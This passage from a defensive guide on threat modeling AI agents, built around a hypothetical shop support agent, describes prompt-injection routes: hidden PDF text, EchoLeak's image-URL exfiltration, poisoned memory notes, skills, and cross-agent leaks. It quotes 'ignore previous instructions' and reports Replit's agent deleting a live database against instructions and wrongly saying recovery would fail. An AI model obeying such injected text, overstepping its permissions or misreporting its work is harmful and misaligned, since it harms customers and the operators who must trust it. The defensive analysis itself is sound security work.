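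Some of these answers should worry the team even before it discusses attacks. The delivery notes in the customer database come from customers, so the team shouldn't treat the database as safe just because the company owns it. The 200-euro limit applies to each refund, but there is no limit on the number of refunds. If a trick works 50 times before finance looks at the monthly total, the shop can lose 50 × 200 = 10,000 euros. The database login also permits changes that no current tool offers, so a developer could later give the agent a tool for editing records without anyone having to grant new access.

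There is no trial of this exact set of questions, but there is some evidence about what people overlook. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people often understand agents mainly through what they can see. They also cared whether an action could be undone and whether they could work out later what had happened. A team left to itself will therefore probably describe the agent's replies and refunds well. It is more likely to need prompting about the service account and the stored notes, which nobody sees on screen.

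Teams also seem to want templates to fill in. After Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed the small company's e-mail system, they surveyed seven members of its development team. Respondents asked for short training sessions, templates such as checklists, and a link to the team's existing tickets.

The settings are worth consulting because descriptions of software are often unreliable. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) reviews research on Android apps that compares what an app's description leads users to expect with the sensitive permissions the app requests. One of these projects covered 45,811 apps, and later work found vague descriptions on other platforms too. A page that describes the agent its developers meant to build has the same weakness.

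### The case for plain words

The most explicit defence of describing an agent by its actions is in Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) define a capability as an action the system can carry out on its own with its available tools and resources. They give three reasons for starting with capabilities instead of a list of tools. First, you can't tell much about what an agent can do from a list of tools, because several search products do much the same thing, while a single GitHub connection can allow many different actions. Second, capabilities let an organisation apply stricter controls to agents that can do more. Third, they think laypeople find risks that arise from actions intuitive, whereas technical approaches tend to be esoteric, which hampers adoption.

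ARC's list has 13 capabilities in three groups. The right-hand column applies it to the support agent.

| Group | Capabilities | The support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive: how the agent plans and decides | Planning and goal management; delegating to other agents; choosing tools | Chooses tools and, to a small extent, plans |
| Interaction: how it deals with people and other systems | Conversation; handling images, audio or video; official communication; business transactions; internet search; operating a computer by mouse and keyboard; other programmatic interfaces | Converses with customers, writes to them in the shop's name, pays refunds |
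| Operational: what it does in its own environment | Running code; managing files and data; managing systems | Reads files and customer records |

Khoo and colleagues suggest that developers declare capabilities on a simple form, which a central team then checks. A champion could fill in the form for the lamp shop in a few minutes, and the entries "official communication" and "business transactions" would rightly attract attention.

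The argument about laypeople is plausible, but Khoo and colleagues offer no experiment to support it, and some of their own labels are clearer than others. Most people can guess what a business transaction is, but "other programmatic interfaces" is harder to understand, and its definition relies on terms such as SDKs and RESTful APIs. "File and data management" covers both reading a record and overwriting it, so a tick in that box would not show whether the agent could destroy anything. The list also leaves out who can write the agent's inputs, what it remembers and whose access it uses. ARC covers some of this separately, under the agent's components and design, while the nine questions put it on the same page as what the agent can do.

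The programmer Simon Willison chose plain words for a similar reason. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally that could be used to steal the data. The usual word for such theft is exfiltration, but Willison is "not confident that term is widely understood". That is a guess, but a reasonable one. A support manager who is asked "Could it exfiltrate data?" may well say no, but may be less sure when asked "Could a stranger get it to e-mail him another customer's address?"

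*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with agents based on the same intuition. In one of its three conditions, people set rules in advance about consequences they can recognise, namely what the agent may spend, send, delete or read from private data. In another, people approve each action, and in the third, a model reviews the actions automatically. The experiment compares ways of controlling an agent, so it does not test ARC's claim, which would require comparing a plain and a technical wording of the same facts.

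Plain words also don't help if nobody reads them. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* reviews research showing that Android's permission prompts received little attention and that many users understood them poorly. This is one reason to read the page aloud instead of attaching it to a meeting invitation.

### How shared words go wrong

A phrase can lose its meaning as it becomes popular. TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* observes that analysts and researchers often choose different sets of three properties. It lists seven candidates besides Willison's three, including an agent's speed, unpredictable costs and persuasiveness. If the lamp shop's champion learned Willison's version and a colleague learned one made up of speed, self-improvement and long-term planning, they would disagree about whether the support agent has the trifecta. The champion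 would say yes and the colleague no, and both would be correct by the definitions they learned. Writing out the three properties avoids this confusion and adds only one line.

The meaning of "prompt injection" has also changed. Willison, who coined the term, meant the problem of mixing trusted and untrusted text in the same input. Many people now think it means a user directly tricking a chatbot into doing something embarrassing. A team that understands the term this way would worry about rude replies and might never consider the PDF.

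The name "prompt injection" also invites the comparison with database attacks that David C warns against. Willison named it after one of them, SQL injection, because the underlying problem is the same. He is right about that, but David C is right that the comparison misleads people about the fix. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. People who reason from that history will expect a similar fix for agents, which may never come, or will try to block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can reword endlessly. In the one-page description, the team can leave out the name and write that the agent may treat a stranger's text as an instruction and that nothing reliably prevents this.

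We often describe software in words meant for people, and those words create expectations. SC Media (2026) reported on several talks about this at two security conferences in Las Vegas in August. Dwayne McDaniel, of the security company GitGuardian, argued that people who treat agents like humans also govern them like humans, giving an agent keys to sensitive systems as they would give an employee a password, without checking what it is trying to do. The habit is hard to avoid, since even "trying" is a word for what people do. Ben Hanson, of the agent security company Zenity, proposed eight terms, including authority for what an agent may do, behavior for what it does, and intent for what it is trying to do. A developer can look up an agent's authority in the settings and its behavior in the logs, but there is no comparable place to look up its intent.

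The nine questions have the same flaw, because "see", "remember" and "trust" describe people. These words do little harm if each answer names something a developer could check, such as a folder, an account or a setting. "The agent knows not to share addresses" names nothing to check. A better answer is "The instructions tell the model not to share addresses, and no other control prevents it." This distinction matters because, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* points out, an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit on what an agent may do.

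Shared words can also hide a disagreement that jargon would have exposed. In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues draw on their earlier study of 20 air traffic management professionals, who averaged seven years' experience of risk assessment. One described the danger as people "using the same words, but they think about totally different things". At the lamp shop, the support manager might use "customer" for anybody who writes in, while the developer might mean a person with an order in the database. Both could agree that "the agent discusses orders only with customers" without noticing that they disagree about whether it may discuss them with a stranger who writes in. Two people can check for this by separately answering a few of the nine questions, particularly the one about who can write what the agent reads, and comparing their answers.

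### Tables and diagrams

Labunets and colleagues also tested whether people understand security information better from a table or from a diagram. Their participants, all students or recent graduates, received finished risk assessments for healthcare and online banking. They then answered questions about, for example, the worst consequence a hacker could cause for data confidentiality. In this study, precision and recall apply to the items in an answer instead of to threats.

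| Average score | First study (69 participants) | Second study (83 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision with a table | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Precision with a diagram | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Recall with a table | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Recall with a diagram | 0.73 | 0.68 |

People who read a diagram overlooked roughly three in ten relevant items, while people who read a table overlooked about one in ten. Most participants rated themselves as novices or beginners in security, so they can reasonably represent many developers. In one of the five groups, 21 Brazilian undergraduates, the differences were not statistically significant, possibly because the text was in English. A shorter paper, also titled *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*, reports a follow-up with 61 professionals with an average of nine years' work experience. Tables again gave the best results, and diagrams with text labels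 did better than diagrams that relied on icons.

A team's preference is a poor guide to whether a visual or textual method will work better. In earlier experiments by Labunets and colleagues, the two performed about equally well, but participants always perceived the visual methods as more effective.

None of these experiments concerns an AI agent. They also tested how well people read a finished assessment, whereas a team describing its agent has to get the facts right. The best form for finding threats seems to depend on the kind of threat. Labunets and colleagues review experiments by Stålhane and others that compared written accounts of misuse with sequence diagrams, which show the messages between parts of a system in order. People found more threats involving a system's functions and its users' behaviour when they used the written accounts, and more threats involving its internal workings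 when they used the diagrams. An agent that strangers can write to faces many threats of both kinds.

A diagram can help people find security-relevant details in an application. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 master's students six questions about each of two similar applications, such as which services one component connects to and whether those connections are encrypted. For one application, the students had the source code and a short text. For the other, they also had a data flow diagram with notes on security features and references to the relevant lines of code. Their average score was 41% higher with the diagram (6.75 out of 9) than without it (4.79), and they took roughly 35 minutes either way.

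The diagrams helped most where students would otherwise have needed to know the programming framework. Scores doubled on the question about connections between services, the only one of the six with a statistically significant improvement on its own. They hardly changed where a component's name revealed the answer. However, the students were given accurate diagrams that a tool had extracted from source code. The experiment shows that a good diagram helps people find facts about a system, but not that drawing one helps a team think of threats or that a hasty sketch would do as well.

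Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, studied a task closer to threat modeling. They asked 98 students in two countries to separate real threats from fabricated ones in a list. When participants also had a sequence diagram, they perceived the data flow diagram as more useful, but it made no significant difference to how well they did. This is compatible with the result from Schneider and colleagues, who compared having a diagram with having none, whereas these students already had a different diagram of the same system. One diagram may be enough. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the findings of Mbaka and colleagues also suggest that written descriptions of the system and the threats are sometimes more useful than the data flow diagram.

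### Capabilities, data flows or assets

A team could start from a list of capabilities, a data flow diagram, or assets (the things worth protecting). Each starting point brings out something different about the support agent.

| Starting point | What it makes obvious | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability list | The agent can send e-mail and pay refunds without approval | Who wrote the e-mail that led to the refund |
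| Data flow diagram | Text from strangers reaches the model, and the model's output reaches the payment service | The 200-euro limit, and which actions nobody can reverse |
| Asset list | Customers' addresses, the shop's money and its good name are at stake | How an attacker would get at them |

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three diagram-based methods, all designed for AI or adapted to it, to their e-mail system. None identified excessive agency, the security term for giving an AI system more power or freedom than its task requires. The omission may be due as much to the methods' lists of threats as to the gap in their diagrams. Still, a capability list makes people write down how much the agent can do, for example whether it can refund only 200 euros or empty the account.

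Opinions differ on whether developers can work from assets. *The analysis approach of ThreatGet* (2021), which describes a threat modeling tool, argues that designers and developers do not usually think in terms of business goals or assets, and that focusing on components makes it easier to involve them. The method that the New York defenders readily adopted does start from an asset, but they were not developers.

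A compromise is to mark the assets on the diagram. In the industrial study by Tuma and colleagues, the participants who found more high-priority threats used an extended diagram that showed assets and their priorities. They traced the most important assets through the system and considered only threats to those. At the lamp shop, the team could star the customer records and the refund tool, then follow every arrow that leads to them.

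There is also a more technical kind of asset list, made up of the parts of an AI system that an attacker might want to read or change. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, who work at Intel, identify eight types:

- inputs
- outputs
- details or explanations of outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training
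- the criteria for testing and monitoring the system
- the results of that testing and monitoring
- hyperparameters, the settings for the model's design, data processing and training

They distinguish nine degrees of control, rather than asking only whether an attacker can read or change an asset. An attacker might read all of an asset, read part of it, infer its properties from outside, or merely observe when the system uses it. Control also weakens as it passes through the system. A stranger who sends the support agent a PDF decides every word of the PDF, but only contributes to the text the model receives and only influences the reply. This description is more precise than "the attacker controls the input", and it helps the team notice what else is in the text the model receives.

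The list is less suitable as a form for a lamp shop to fill in. The shop buys its model, so a supplier controls the parameters, the training data and most of the settings, and nobody at the meeting can describe them. For such parts, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise teams to state and justify their assumptions about the supplier's security.

### Writing down assumptions

People also make assumptions about their own part of the system, and these can cause threats to be left out without anyone noticing. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) collected 640 written assumptions from 91 master's students and five experts. Each had analysed the same online service, which delivers documents such as invoices and payslips, in a two-and-a-half-hour session.

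Most of the assumptions ruled out threats (58% of the students' and 74% of the experts'). A typical one was "Encryption keys are stored safely", which rules out every threat that involves stolen keys. About 40% of all assumptions concerned a security function, often one the writer believed was already in place. Seventy per cent of the students' assumptions stated a supposed fact without mentioning its effect on the analysis, so a later reader could not tell which threats to reconsider if the fact proved wrong.

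Van Landuyt and Joosen judged only 6.5% of the students' assumptions to be clearly implausible, but a quarter of the students and one of the five experts made at least one of these. One student assumed that payslips and invoices contain nothing very sensitive. The researchers acknowledge that the time limit may have encouraged people to rule things out, but a team with 90 minutes is under even more pressure.

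Many of the assumptions contained facts that a data flow diagram has no symbol for, such as where a program runs or which protections are in place. Van Landuyt and Joosen therefore argue against using such diagrams as the main basis for threat modeling. Shostack, discussing another paper in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objects to asking whether these diagrams are "enough", because no single standard suits everybody. The disagreement matters little for a champion, who can write any missing facts in a sentence next to the diagram.

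The harder problem is knowing which assumptions to write down, since listing all of them, as in Microsoft's old process, is impractical. The results of Van Landuyt and Joosen suggest a smaller job, which is to record an assumption at the moment someone uses it to dismiss a threat. In practice, whenever a person at the meeting says "that can't happen because", the rest of the sentence goes on the page. Shostack's template for this, which Van Landuyt and Joosen describe, has fields for the impact if the assumption is wrong, whom to ask, and who is following up. With a column for the dismissed threat, the lamp shop's entries might look like this:

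| Assumption (invented) | Threat it dismisses | Impact if wrong | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund tool refuses a second refund for the same order | A customer claims twice for one lamp | Up to 200 euros lost each time | The payments team |
| The PDF converter drops text that a person could not see | An attachment contains hidden instructions | A stranger can steer the agent, and an employee who opens the file notices nothing | The developer who set up the converter |
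| The model's supplier does not store customers' e-mails | Customer data leaks from the supplier | The shop has to explain a leak that it cannot investigate | Whoever signed the contract |

Each entry also needs the name of the person who will find the answer. For the converter, that person can find out in a few minutes by running a PDF with white text on a white background through it and checking whether the text appears in the output. Even if the hidden text disappears, the assumption rules out fewer attacks than it seems to, because a model can also follow instructions in visible text.

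## A first screening: dangerous combinations of access

Once the one-page description is complete, a team can run two tests on it before looking for individual threats. Each test takes a few minutes and requires no security training. Both check whether the agent combines three kinds of access that are far more dangerous together than separately.

### Three conditions

The older test is the lethal trifecta, which Willison described in June 2025. An agent has the trifecta if it combines:

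- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, through any mechanism that could bring an attacker's text or images to the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data

Untrusted content brings in the attacker's instructions, private data gives the attacker something worth taking, and the external channel carries it out. Willison's example is an e-mail with instructions for an assistant to forward its owner's password resets to another address and then delete them from the inbox. Willison lists 17 products in which this kind of attack had turned up between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the external channel. But they cannot do the same for a team that connects its own tools, since each tool may add another external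 channel.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, adapts the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something, such as a database record, a file or a bank balance. A new session starts without the earlier text in the model's context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work on its own. At a minimum, a person has to approve its actions, or the team needs "another reliable means of validation".

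| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| What the agent can reach | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change something |
| Harm in view | Theft of data | Theft of data and harmful actions |
| Advice if all three are present | Avoid the combination | Remove one, or supervise the agent |

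### Why the tests need no probabilities

The agent fails a test only if all three of its statements are true, so the team can make it pass by making any one of them false. The statements describe what the agent can do, which a developer can check in the settings. The team doesn't have to estimate how often the model will obey a hostile e-mail, which depends on the model, the wording and the attacker's patience.

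Willison complains that vendors often advertise injection filters that catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. Suppose a filter misses each hostile e-mail with an independent chance of 5%, and an attacker sends 50 of them. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But if the agent has no way to send data out, the attacker can't steal any, even if all 50 e-mails fool the model.

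*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) includes a case that compares an agent with and without the ability to send mail. The agent first had two skills (add-ons that give an agent new abilities), one for reading mail and one for sending it. A user asked it to check the inbox and handle whatever was needed, and a phishing e-mail in the inbox got the agent to send data to the attacker. Without the sending skill, the same request and e-mail led to no leak.

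If the answers are right, a pass rules out this route for stealing data, but a fail shows only that the route exists, not that the model will follow it. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often a flagged combination is a real risk. The researchers took 651 skills that had each passed a check for ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 22.25% had a forbidden combination once both skills were installed. A human reviewer, helped by two language models, examined 200 of the flagged combinations. From the weighted results, the researchers estimated that only about 18% of the flags pointed to a real risk.

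A product team should get fewer false alarms than Wang and colleagues did, because its developers can look up what the agent is allowed to do, whereas the researchers identified capabilities by automatically searching code and descriptions for telltale patterns. But an agent may not use every capability it has. When the researchers directly asked agents to download and run a program, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 attempted at least the download in all 39 trials, while Sonnet 4.6 refused. Such refusals may not protect a team for long, because the supplier may replace the model as soon as next month.

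### The dispute over actions that leak nothing

The two tests differ most over actions that do damage without revealing anything. Suppose the lamp shop's agent could issue refunds but could not send messages. It would pass the trifecta test, yet a hidden instruction in a PDF could still make it pay out 200 euros repeatedly. The Rule of Two catches this because it covers actions that change something, such as issuing a refund.

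In *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule for this reason, calling the focus on stolen data the one problem with the trifecta. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change state. He pointed out that this pair can cause harm even without private data, and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

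Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may therefore write and communicate freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox (an environment cut off from real systems). Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reading resolves the objection, but it also makes B and C overlap. The shop's refund tool is a sensitive system, and using it changes something, so that one tool gives the agent both properties. For an agent like this, the rule reduces to requiring a person's approval for any action that matters if the agent reads what strangers write. A team that remembers B as "private data" will miss this overlap. The team could instead ask on its own form whether the agent can reach anything where a wrong change would hurt the company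 or a customer.

### Three redesigns of the support agent

The hypothetical support agent fails both tests because it reads what strangers send, can look up every customer, and can message any address and pay refunds without approval. The shop could change the design in three ways.

| Redesign (invented) | Condition it removes | Trifecta test | Rule of Two | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
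| Replies go only to the writer's address on file, without links or images | External communication that could leak other people's data | Pass, if the agent can also open only that customer's record | Fail: refunds and saved notes | Tracking links, messages to couriers, automatic replies to people without an account |
| A person approves every refund | Part of "change state" | Fail: no condition removed | Fail: e-mail to any address | Staff time and quick refunds |
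| One model reads, another acts | Untrusted content, for the model that has the tools | Pass | Pass | Good answers to unusual requests |

The first redesign has a gap unless the shop also restricts the search tool. A thief who is a registered customer could ask about someone else's order and receive the answer at his own address on file. The surrounding program therefore has to choose the record and the recipient, and the model must not be able to change either. Someone who forges a customer's address then learns nothing, because the reply goes to the real customer.

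Having an employee approve refunds does little for privacy, because the agent can still e-mail customer data to a stranger. It does protect the shop's money, and the extra work is modest. If 30 of the 300 daily e-mails lead to a refund request and each takes two minutes to check, the employee spends an hour a day on them. The larger risk is that the employee starts approving requests without checking them. Meta notes that a design that satisfies its rule can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, raises the concern that approvals people click through may create only an illusion of oversight. The employee should compare the original complaint with the payment record rather than rely on the agent's summary, because an attacker who can steer the agent can also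 steer what it writes there.

In the split design, the first model reads the e-mail and the PDF but has no tools. It fills in a form with an order number, an amount and one of ten types of complaint. The second model has the tools and sees only the form. This works only if no field accepts free text and the second model never sees the delivery notes that customers type into their own records, or notes that the agent saved after reading e-mails. The split blocks instructions, but a customer can still get a refund by claiming that an intact lamp is broken. A customer whose problem isn't among the ten types gets an answer to a different problem.

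A looser split would keep more of the agent's usefulness. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores the untrusted material and passes only short hints to a second agent, which acts. On three benchmarks, this kept much of the original agent's usefulness and substantially reduced successful attacks. Developers could adjust the balance between the two by changing how much the hints may contain. However, the design has no formal guarantee. Stricter designs, such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL, enforce the separation in code.

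The lamp shop could reasonably begin by combining the first two redesigns and switching off the saved notes. The agent would then only send people information about their own orders, and couldn't change anything without an employee. It would still answer routine questions at night, which is probably most of what the shop wanted from it.

### EchoLeak and the unnoticed way out

An attack from 2025 shows how a team could apply the trifecta test and get the wrong answer. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their e-mails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single e-mail, which the recipient did not have to open (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the hostile e-mail along with internal material. Instructions hidden in the e-mail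 then made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, and that request carried the details to the attacker.

The trifecta test should flag Copilot, because it had access to private data, read e-mail from outsiders and had a way to send data out. But Copilot could not send e-mail on its own, so a team working from a list of its tools might well have concluded that it could not send data out, and passed it. Willison's definition of sending data out also includes loading an image and even showing a link for someone to click. To apply the test correctly, a team has to ask what happens to the agent's output after the model produces it.

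The attack also got past three defences: a classifier meant to detect injections, a filter for outgoing links, and a list of approved web domains. The list failed because an approved Microsoft service could fetch outside addresses. If the lamp shop allowed links to a few approved sites, it would need to check what else those sites can do.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. When the details became public on 11 June, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches apparently added options to keep external messages out of Copilot in some contexts. Excluding these messages removes the untrusted content, but Copilot may then miss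 relevant mail.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, although the theft was a demonstration by researchers. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The trifecta is a generalisation from those attacks, so its fit with EchoLeak is little evidence of how well it would predict a new kind of attack.

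### The Replit deletion and harm without an attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did this during a freeze on changes to live systems, although it had been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval. The agent then wrote that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin recovered it manually. Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

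The trifecta test would not have revealed this risk to Lemkin, since no outsider supplied instructions and nobody stole data. The Rule of Two would probably have allowed the agent too. The agent could access and change a sensitive system, but nothing in the account suggests that untrustworthy text played a part. One of Meta's examples of an acceptable design is an internal coding agent that can change production systems as long as filters keep untrustworthy data away from it. Meta states that the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes.

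An accident needs only two of the three properties, access to a sensitive system (B) and the ability to change anything (C). The freeze had evidently left Replit's agent able to write to the live database. Replit's fixes include automatic separation of the development database from the live one, which removes B, and a planning-only mode, which removes C. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data.

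A champion can cover this gap by also asking whether a single bad run could do serious damage even if everyone involved is honest. The row on irreversible actions in the one-page description helps answer this. At the lamp shop, the agent's database login would already allow it to edit customer records, so adding a tool for this could lead to an accident like Replit's.

### When every part passes

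A team that tests the parts of a system separately can also miss attacks that combine them. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) discusses an attack pattern that the security company Snyk reported, in which an agent uses one tool server to fetch web pages and another to convert files. A user asks for a summary of a page, and hidden instructions on the page lead the agent to read a local file and send its contents to the attacker. Each step looks valid on its own, so the harm is visible only in the whole sequence.

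A dangerous combination of access can also be split between agents. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes "cross-agent trifectas", in which one agent reads sensitive data and writes to a shared file, and another reads the file and sends the data out. The paper proposes labelling the file with a record of what its writer has read. The system then blocks the second agent from sending anything until an authorised step has removed the sensitive content.

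Few product teams have such labels, but teams without them can apply the tests to everything that shares a folder, database or mailbox with the agent. The split design for the lamp shop depends heavily on the form for the same reason. If the form accepted free text, each model would still pass the tests on its own, but the combined system would fail them.

Stored notes cause a similar problem across sessions. The Rule of Two applies within a session, but a note saved after the agent reads a hostile e-mail can carry instructions into a later session, where the text looks like the agent's own work. *ASTELD* (2026) describes this risk in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. An attacker's instructions can end up in OpenClaw's memory files and survive a restart. Meta's wording doesn't make clear whether saving a note counts as changing state. It is safer to count it, and to treat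 a note as untrusted if the agent had read untrusted content before writing it.

Add-ons can carry hostile instructions too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that whoever writes a skill can put them in its instruction file, and cites work showing that three lines of text are enough to redirect an agent. A legitimate skill can also bring in hostile text from outside. At the lamp shop, the outside firm's PDF converter is therefore a possible source of hostile instructions, even when the customer's PDF is harmless.

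This makes the question about untrusted content the easiest to get wrong, as with the delivery notes in the shop's own database. Private data can also be in unexpected places. The programmer Duffield, discussing coding agents, points out that a bug ticket may contain confidential details and that the source code is itself private. If a team answers wrongly, a detector is unlikely to protect it. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), two injection classifiers did no better than chance at distinguishing ordinary work e-mails from versions with an added clause asserting authority.

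### Widely recommended, and almost always failed

The trifecta has spread quickly from a programmer's weblog into official guidance. TechTarget assumes that every chief information security officer has probably heard of it, even if they don't all mean the same three properties. According to *ASTELD*, Microsoft's security analysis of OpenClaw uses it. The Frontier Model Forum calls it a useful framework and says prohibiting the full combination may help in higher-risk uses, but warns that this can make agents less useful.

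In 2026, the SANS Institute and Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave similar advice in a joint guide. AWS's *Agentic security* summarises the advice as using designs that prevent "any single component" from combining all three. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes another principle from the guide: "The model is never the control." This means that permissions and the program that runs the tools have to enforce the limits. However, a chain of agents can leak data even if no single component combines all three.

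These recommendations are based on how the attacks work. No trials compare teams that used the tests with teams that didn't, so nobody can say how many incidents the tests prevent. A company may also learn little from the tests, because nearly all of its agents could fail them. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 production agents and found the trifecta "nearly universal".

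Neelou and colleagues suggest starting with two other questions: whether the agent executes tools, and whether it does so in a sandbox. In their data, tool execution alone explains 76% of the variation in how much damage a compromised agent could do. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because they assigned the damage scores themselves and an agent without tools can hardly score high. A team can add a sandbox, a fixed recipient or an approval step without giving up the agent's main job. When an agent fails the screening, the team can consider each of the three conditions and decide which one its users could most easily do without.

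## Asking what can go wrong: short lists and long catalogues

From a failed screening, the lamp shop learns that its agent has too much access, but not which things could go wrong. To find those, most teams need something to prompt them. A short list fits on a card, and the team has to work out what each item means for its own agent. A long catalogue describes many more threats, including some that nobody on the team has heard of, but someone has to read it and discard the entries that don't apply.

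Some catalogues are very long. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. Reviewing the subtechniques alone, at one minute each, would take almost two hours. A lack of material is also probably not developers' main problem. The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed felt ill-equipped to assess agent risks, and the researchers did not think a shortage of resources fully explained this.

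### Eight prompts on a card

PHANTOM-B is a list of eight threats for the parts of a system that contain a language model. Its name comes from the threats' initials. Shostack (2026) presents it in *PHANTOM-B* as a counterpart to STRIDE, which a team still applies to the whole system.

The first is prompt injection. Attackers can spread it over several messages to get past filters. It also need not look like an instruction, so a filter for known phrases can miss it. In Shostack's example, an expense claim includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve employees' extravagant expenses than to argue, and a model with no other controls approves a stay at the Ritz.

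Hallucination means output that conflicts with facts, mathematics or common sense. Shostack's remark that language models are "shockingly bad at math" is out of date, since the best models now solve research problems in mathematics. Asking about hallucination is still useful, because a model that is good at mathematics can promise a customer a warranty that the shop doesn't offer.

Anthropomorphization means treating the model as a person with intentions or a conscience. A team that does this may expect "do not refund undamaged lamps" to work on the agent as it would on an employee. Shostack wonders whether such an instruction might make the forbidden action more likely. *Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026), a recap of his talk that August, goes further and claims that such instructions tend to backfire. He offers no evidence for either statement, but a team can test its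 own agent with and without the instruction.

Non-explainability is a problem when a company has to justify what its agent did. Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much, because it will produce a plausible story instead of an accurate account. The lamp shop would need its own log of what the agent read and which tools it used.

Training issues are accidental or deliberate flaws in the data that someone else used to train the model. Shostack cites research by Souly and colleagues in which roughly 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes, for example by making a certain phrase trigger a certain behaviour. The shop can't change the training data, but it can consider this risk when choosing a model.

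Over-reliance means accepting the model's output because checking it would take time or money. A team can know that its agent is software and still let it pay refunds unsupervised. One of Shostack's students called a model-generated diagram "pretty good" even though it showed no trust boundaries, a topic the class had discussed.

Missing security engineering is a catch-all for the ordinary security work that a team may skip when rushing to ship. The last item is biases, which a company inherits from whoever collected the data and trained the model. The lamp shop's agent might treat complaints in clumsy English as more suspect.

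Shostack intends the eight as prompts, not categories. A team starts from one of them and looks for specific ways it could happen, but doesn't have to decide where each threat belongs. Unsupervised refunds, for example, could count as over-reliance or as missing security engineering. This overlap would be a flaw if the team were using the list to classify threats, but it doesn't interfere with finding them.

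Shostack turns the list of eight threats into nine questions for a team. The extra question is about which data the model can reach and where that data could end up. It has no letter of its own, so a team that remembers only the eight names could skip it. It may be the most important question for an agent that can look up every customer, and a champion should add it to the card.

Shostack deliberately left out threats to those who train models, but this omission doesn't affect a company that buys its model. He also left out safeguards, because other publications cover them and they change faster than the threats do. This keeps the list short, but the team has to look for solutions elsewhere. Developers who hear only about problems may do little about them, as in the project where a consultant offered few solutions.

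The evidence for PHANTOM-B comes from its author, Shostack, who claims in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that a team can apply it in under an hour and that he validated it with large cloud companies and banks, but gives no data. There seems to be no controlled trial yet. Shostack also compares seven tools in a table, but such tables mostly show what the makers of each tool consider important. In his, only PHANTOM-B gets "low" for both the effort to learn it and the effort to use it, though it also gets "low" for detail. The table includes OWASP's older list for language models but not its newer one for agents. Chang and colleagues made a similar table, in which only their own framework gets "Yes" in all seven rows.

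### Ten risks drawn from incidents

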